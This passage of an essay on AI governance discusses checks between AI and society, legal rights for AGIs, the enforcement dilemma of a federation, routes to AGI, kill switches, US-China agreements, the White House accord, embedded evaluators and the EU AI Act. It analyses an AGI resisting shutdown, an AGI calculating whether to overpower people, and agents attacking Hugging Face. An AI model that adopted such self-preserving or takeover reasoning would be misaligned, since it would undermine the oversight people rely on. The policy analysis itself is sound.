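Another British case had a better outcome. In 2020, the government cancelled exams because of COVID-19 and used an algorithm to grade students. The algorithm marked down students from disadvantaged schools, and after a public outcry the government replaced its grades with teachers' assessments. People could reverse this decision because the harm was visible and teachers could still grade students themselves. A society that had let AI do all its teaching for twenty years would not have teachers to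 turn to.

### People, states, companies and AI

Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues propose treating some AI systems as a fourth actor in society, alongside people, the state and companies. They count a system as an actor if others have to adjust to its decisions and can't easily avoid or override them, as when a bank freezes an account because an algorithm flags it for suspected fraud. They don't claim that these systems are conscious or deserve legal personhood.

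Each of the four can hold power over money, information, public opinion, legitimate authority and physical force. The aim is to stop any one of the four from dominating the others. This differs from an AGI federation, where AI systems mainly check other AI systems. The table gives some of the checks that Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues list between AI and the other three.

| Actor | How it can check AI | How AI can act on it |
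|---|---|---|
| People | Refuse to use it, organise against it | Manipulate choices, weaken attention |
| State | Pass laws, ban systems, switch them off | Move faster than regulation, spread misinformation |
| Companies | Control training data, limit abilities | Automate decisions, disrupt markets |

One argument is that an AI system gets its authority from people who hand over their judgement because they believe the system is objective and efficient. After a bad mistake, a government can try to regain trust by holding hearings and replacing its leaders. An AI system has no comparable way to restore its authority, so people have to create one through audits, appeals and oversight bodies. Language models can already write a persuasive apology, but an apology doesn't show that anything has changed, which makes outside checks more important.

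Their proposals divide authority as a federal constitution does. Communities could refuse an AI system after an assessment of its effects, people could override it in high-stakes matters, and its authority would expire unless they renewed it. National institutions could demand records and would ban AI from certain decisions, such as criminal sentences and asylum claims. The state would also own some AI infrastructure so that it wouldn't depend entirely on companies.

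Under this scheme, the fishing town could reject a new water system even if the other members of the federation approved it. A system's authority would also expire unless residents renewed it, so they wouldn't have to organise a campaign to remove one that had served them badly. But if nobody else could run the pumps, they would have to renew its authority whatever it had done. A town that wanted a real choice would need to keep some people trained, and perhaps have them run the pumps for a week every year.

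Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues accept that stability isn't enough. They rate societies on both stability and "aspiration", which includes people's freedom to make choices and pursue their own aims. An orderly federation that left people little to decide would score well on stability but badly on aspiration. They call this "surviving not thriving". They also warn of "governance theater", in which committees multiply but decisions stall.

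The scheme is most vulnerable to the problem that Kulveit and colleagues describe, which is that people's rights could remain in law but lose much of their force if AI made people less necessary. People's checks on the state and companies include votes, protests, strikes and consumer choice. A strike works because an employer needs the workers, and a boycott works because a company needs the customers. The scheme also assumes a liberal democracy with a market economy, so it offers less to people under other governments.

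### Would legal rights for AI make peace more attractive?

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, instead propose giving AGIs a reason to want people around. They argue that current law pushes people and AGIs towards conflict. An AGI is its developer's property, and a developer whose AGI shares only 40% of its goals would gain by replacing it with one that shares 80%. The AGI has a reason to resist, because it can't achieve its goals once it is switched off. Each side knows this about the other, so each does best to strike first, even though both would be better off at peace.

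Threats of punishment don't solve this, because an AGI that already expects to be switched off has little more to lose. One argument is that a right not to be switched off wouldn't be enough either, because people couldn't credibly promise to respect it as AGIs became more capable, and it would help the AGI mainly by leaving people worse off.

Salib and Goldstein propose that AGIs should be able to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as corporations can. A contract in which people and AGIs agreed not to destroy each other wouldn't work, because the side that was destroyed couldn't sue. But they could make billions of small deals, in which people might, for example, provide computing power in return for a cancer treatment. Each deal would benefit both sides, and an attack would end all future deals.

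Suppose an AGI values overpowering people at 100, after allowing for the risk of failure. Trade with people is worth 8 a year to it, and each year there is a 5% chance that the trade ends for a reason other than an attack by the AGI. Peace is then worth 8/0.05 = 160, so the AGI gains more by continuing to trade. If the trade were worth only 4 a year, peace would be worth 80 and the AGI would gain more by attacking. Legal rights therefore help keep the peace only while people have enough to offer in trade.

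Salib and Goldstein think this could last longer than many people expect, because of comparative advantage. Suppose that in an hour an AGI can write 100 reports or make 20 safety inspections, while a person can write one report or make two inspections. The AGI gives up five reports for each inspection it makes, while the person gives up only half a report. Both gain if the AGI trades two reports for each inspection the person makes, even though the AGI is better at both jobs.

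An AGI would have this reason to trade with people only while its own time is scarce. If it could run another copy of itself for less than a person needs to live on, it would use the copy instead of the person. A federation would make the problem worse if its members could get nearly everything they wanted from each other, because trade with people would then be a small part of what each member stood to lose.

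Salib and Goldstein say that these rights are "not a panacea", and that law should also impose duties on AGIs. Property would make some duties easier to enforce, because an AGI that owns something can lose it in a lawsuit. But Kulveit and colleagues suggest restricting what AI systems can own, because wealthy AI systems could gradually take over the economy. Both concerns seem reasonable, but the proposals conflict. Rights to property and trade might prevent a sudden war but also speed up people's gradual loss of influence.

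Property would also give a member system interests of its own. If the farmers' system owned shares in the valley's water, it might bargain for a high price when the farmers needed a low one. A federation could let its member systems own computing power but not anything they negotiate over on people's behalf, as many courts bar judges from hearing cases about companies whose shares they hold.

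## Who could set up such a federation, and who would enforce it?

Rules about what a member system may own, or when people may dismiss it, matter only if powerful companies and governments agree to follow them. The companies and governments best able to build an AGI federation are also those whose power it would limit most.

### Why would the strongest agree?

Assis admits this problem in his forum proposal for a Gardener Federation. Its 25% "anti-capture clause" would restrict the companies and states that could supply the federation's chips and software. He thinks the obstacle is political, and that overcoming it will probably take a disaster or some other great shock.

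History partly supports him. France, West Germany and four other countries put their coal and steel industries under a joint authority in 1951, six years after the Second World War ended. But no war prompted countries to set up Intelsat, an international organisation to run communications satellites, in 1964. The United States had the best technology, and the others wanted a share in a system they couldn't easily build alone.

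A leader might also join if the terms were good enough. Suppose four powers are racing to build AGI, with a 30% chance that the race ends in a disaster that leaves them all with nothing. Otherwise one of them wins everything, which is worth 100 points. A federation would avoid the disaster and divide the 100 points.

If all four are equally likely to win, the race is worth 17.5 points to each (0.7 × 25), so an equal share of 25 is better. But a leader with a 60% chance of winning expects 42 points from the race and would refuse an equal share. It might accept 45, which would leave about 18 for each of the other three, who expect about 9 each from the race. All four would gain, but they would start the federation with unequal shares.

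The deal also depends on how likely the leader thinks a disaster is. If it thought there was no risk, it would want at least 60 points. Agreement would be easiest before anyone knew who would lead, but fewer people would then see a need for one.

Weaker countries could also pressure the leader. Forethought suggests that countries in the semiconductor supply chain could threaten to withhold chips or the machines that make them, sell them to China instead, or start their own AGI project. It concedes that many of these threats are far from likely today, but expects governments to behave differently if they believe AGI is close and fear losing all their power to whoever builds it.

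### The enforcement dilemma

A federation's enforcement layer has to be strong enough to restrain any member, but not so strong that whoever captures it could rule everyone else.

Suppose the members' combined power is 100, and the strongest member has *s*. The enforcement layer needs power *e* greater than *s* to restrain that member without help. But if the strongest member captured the layer, it would control *e* + *s*, and the other members would have 100 − *s*. They could resist only if *e* were less than 100 − 2*s*. Both conditions can hold only if the strongest member has less than a third of the members' power.

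| Strongest member's power | Power the layer needs to restrain it | Most the layer can have if others are to survive its capture |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | More than 20 | Less than 60 |
| 30 | More than 30 | Less than 40 |
| 40 | More than 40 | Less than 20 |

In the last row, no enforcement layer is both strong enough and safe enough. A federation could reach that point quickly. In the race where the leader doubles its capability every 4 months and its four rivals double theirs every 5, the leader passes the one-third limit after 20 months.

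One way around this is to give the enforcement layer almost no force of its own. Most courts work like this, since judges rely on police and officials to carry out their rulings. The members would then have to act together against a rule-breaker, and enforcement would fail if some of them sided with it.

Another option is to give the layer only the power to stop things, for example by switching off chips, and to divide the keys among many people. Someone could still use such a switch for blackmail, though not to run a country. If hospitals and power stations depended on the chips, a threat to switch off the chips might change an election.

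A member could also gain control of the enforcers without attacking them. It could offer inspectors well-paid jobs, threaten to withhold its share of their budget, or supply the software they use. If inspectors needed the leading member's AI to read that member's records, this dependence alone might give it control. A federation could reduce this danger by funding inspections through a tax that no member can withhold, and by having one body inspect members and another impose penalties. Inspectors might still depend on a single company if it made the only AI good enough for inspections.

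### Four routes to AGI

Whoever builds the first AGIs would have the most influence over any federation that followed. The table compares three ways the first AGIs could be built, along with a negotiated halt, which would postpone AGI.

| Route | Concentration of power | Racing | Security | Legitimacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several regulated private developers | Divided among companies, but one government may regulate most of them | Continues | Thieves have several companies to target | Voters in the companies' home countries have a say |
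| Rival national systems under mutual deterrence | Divided among states, but concentrated within each | Continues until a rival threatens to attack | Depends on accurate spying | Rests on threats |
| One international project | High, unless members can restrain each other | Low among members, may continue with outsiders | Strong protection, but more governments involved | Wider than one country, far narrower than the world |
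| A negotiated halt | Today's leaders keep their advantage | Stops if inspections work | Secret projects are the main danger | Broad if many countries agree, though everyone waits for benefits |

Regulated private development is closest to what exists now, and would produce several AGIs owned by different companies. The companies would still have reasons to cut corners, and people in other countries would have little say in how those companies behaved. An agreement between companies to slow down might also break antitrust laws. Plaintiffs have already filed antitrust suits over AI companies' alleged coordination to "pace" development, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

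Under mutual deterrence, each state would threaten to sabotage any foreign project that seemed about to give its owner permanent dominance. A state might begin with cyberattacks and, if those failed, bomb data centres. Supporters call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

Deterrence is the easiest route to begin because it needs no treaty. But it works only if states can tell what their rivals are doing. The Soviet Union signed a ban on biological weapons in 1972 and then secretly employed tens of thousands of people to develop them, and Western governments learned the true scale only from defectors. A secret AGI project might need far fewer people, and could use data centres that also serve ordinary customers. States might therefore miss a real project or attack a harmless one. Deterrence between states would also not stop a president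 from using his own country's AGI against its citizens.

A negotiated halt would give people time to work out how to align AGI and who should control it. Some campaigners want to pause the most advanced training until there is good reason to think it is safe, while others want to ban superintelligence for about twenty years. In either case, inspectors would have to count chips and check what companies used them for. This would get harder as better algorithms allowed smaller data centres to train dangerous systems. A country that cheated could also gain a larger lead than in an open race, because the honest countries would have stopped.

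### An Intelsat for AGI

Forethought models its international project on Intelsat. The founders would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, plus the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are important to the chip supply chain. Forethought leaves China out of the founding group because it doubts the United States would accept China as a founder, but China could join later. Forethought concedes that the group is unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population.

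Members would need the project's permission to train any model using more than 10²⁷ calculations. The project would hire one or more companies to build AGI. Outside countries that followed the same limit and didn't attack members would receive a share of the profits and access to some of the models. Countries that broke the limit would lose all AI-related trade.

The main attraction is that a project with no close competitor could pause for a few months when it saw something dangerous, whereas a company in a race might not. The project would also make it harder for one country to use AGI to dominate the rest, compared with an American government project. Forethought worries about the concentration of power, and also that the project could be slow and badly run.

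Votes would depend on how much of the project each country owned:

| Owner | Share |
|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
| The other eight founders together | 15% |
| Countries that follow the rules | 10% |
| For sale to other countries, companies and individuals | 23% |

The United States could therefore decide most questions alone. Major decisions, such as what values to give the AI or when to release it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, so the United States would have to persuade at least five of the other eight.

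The condition that the founders must agree may be more important than it looks, because companies and individuals could buy shares but not vote. If they bought the whole 23%, and the project counted only voting shares, the United States would have 52 of 77 votes, or 67.5%, enough to pass the two-thirds test by itself. Only the founders' condition would then restrain it, and Forethought's draft treaty omits it. A small country that joined for this protection would need to make sure the final text included it.

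Forethought would back up votes with control over the hardware and the AI model. Half of the computing power would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to "kill switches" for the data centres. The project would also encrypt the model and divide it among the founders, so nobody could use it unless two-thirds of them agreed.

These measures offer a practical answer to the enforcement dilemma by dividing the power to stop the project among several governments. They would probably work best against someone who tried to steal a stored copy of the AI. The operators would have to decrypt the AI to run it, so if the United States seized a data centre where it was already running, the other founders would depend on the kill switch, which American engineers might have disabled beforehand. If any one founder could use a kill switch alone, hackers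 who broke into New Zealand's system could halt the whole project.

Although the project would be a single authority over AGI, it could hire three companies to build separate systems, have the systems check each other, and require the founders' approval before any system took irreversible action. This would combine the independent systems of private development with a common authority, which private development lacks. However, three systems built for one customer might share more faults than three built by competitors.

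The draft treaty would be temporary, with a permanent agreement due within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. A temporary treaty is sensible because nobody can write good permanent rules for AGI yet. But if AGI made the United States much stronger, the other founders would have to negotiate the permanent agreement from a far weaker position.

### What the United States and China have agreed

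No government or company has created an AGI federation, but their recent agreements show what limits they will accept on themselves.

The United States and China held their first dialogue on AI during trade talks in September 2026, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month, after Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met, both governments announced a continuing dialogue and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes their statements, which use almost the same words, except that the American one calls AI "super intelligence". The statements commit the two countries to talk, but don't limit what either can build.

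Even an incident channel needs rules. Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist, told VOA in *US, China plan AI incident channel* that the US and China would first have to require their AI companies to report serious incidents, then agree on which ones were serious enough to tell each other about. A likely example is an AI agent that breaks into computers in the other country.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Trump and Xi agreed in November that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither government has explained how anyone would check this, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. The two governments also have to decide which operations count as major and how much a person has to do, since an officer who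 gets thirty seconds to approve an AI's list of targets is technically involved.

The agreement doesn't cover civilian AI or the race to build more capable systems. Bessent said American companies had to keep their lead, and the United States further restricted China's access to advanced chips the week of the meeting. Trump told other leaders at the summit that his country opposed "any form of globalist regulation" (The Daily Jagran, *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'*, 2026). A negotiated halt looks very unlikely while that remains American policy. Trump might more readily accept an international project that the United States mostly controlled, but he would still have to let other governments block some American decisions.

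### The White House accord

On September 29, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's AI company signed a one-page accord with Trump. They promised to monitor their models for dangerous abilities and for attempts to break into other computers. They also promised to hire an outside auditor and to have an internal team check the monitoring, with an independent board committee overseeing both.

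The accord is voluntary. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that it has no formal enforcement mechanism, although Trump called it "morally binding". CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that on December 3 the companies agreed to form the internal teams and hire the auditors by the end of 2026, and to set minimum standards for their controls by January 31, 2027. These deadlines will make it easier to notice if a company breaks its promise, but there is still no penalty for doing so.

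The accord also covers only the companies that signed it. American states have gone further by requiring safety plans and incident reports by law, and Illinois requires safety audits. Crowell & Moring report that Congress is considering a similar national law.

### Evaluators inside AI companies

Outside evaluators used to test most models shortly before release. But OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face much earlier in development. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the finished model therefore couldn't have caught the problem. Apollo wants evaluators to have the same access as employees for this reason. Apollo has an interest in the outcome because it has become one of OpenAI's evaluators.

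According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company has begun giving METR "employee-like access", and METR will publish its risk assessments. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside groups on November 16. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

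Evaluators' independence is also a problem. Anthropic pays one of its evaluators, Accenture, and the two companies run a joint business group. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* contrasts this with an open letter in which evaluators said they shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. According to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), two of them believe they were really dismissed for how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes.

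An evaluator's main power is to publish its findings. That can embarrass a company or prompt a government to act, but it can't stop a training run. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the evaluations may achieve little if companies give them too few resources or ignore them when making decisions. In an AGI federation, inspectors would need a legal right to stay even when a member wanted them to leave.

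### The European Union's legal powers

The European Union has gone beyond voluntary promises with its AI Act, adopted in 2024. The Act covers general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. All developers of these models have to document how they made them. Developers of the most powerful models also have to test them, reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this stricter group if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations, one hundredth of Forethought's limit.

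The Act gave the European Commission, the EU's executive body, power to enforce these rules from August 2026. The Commission can demand documents, run its own evaluation of a model, and order the developer to restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

That is enough to matter to a company that wants European customers. But the Act doesn't apply to AI that governments use only for military or national security purposes, and it may not cover a model that a company keeps for internal research. The Commission could order such a company to keep a dangerous model out of Europe, but it couldn't stop the company from using the model elsewhere to build a more powerful one.
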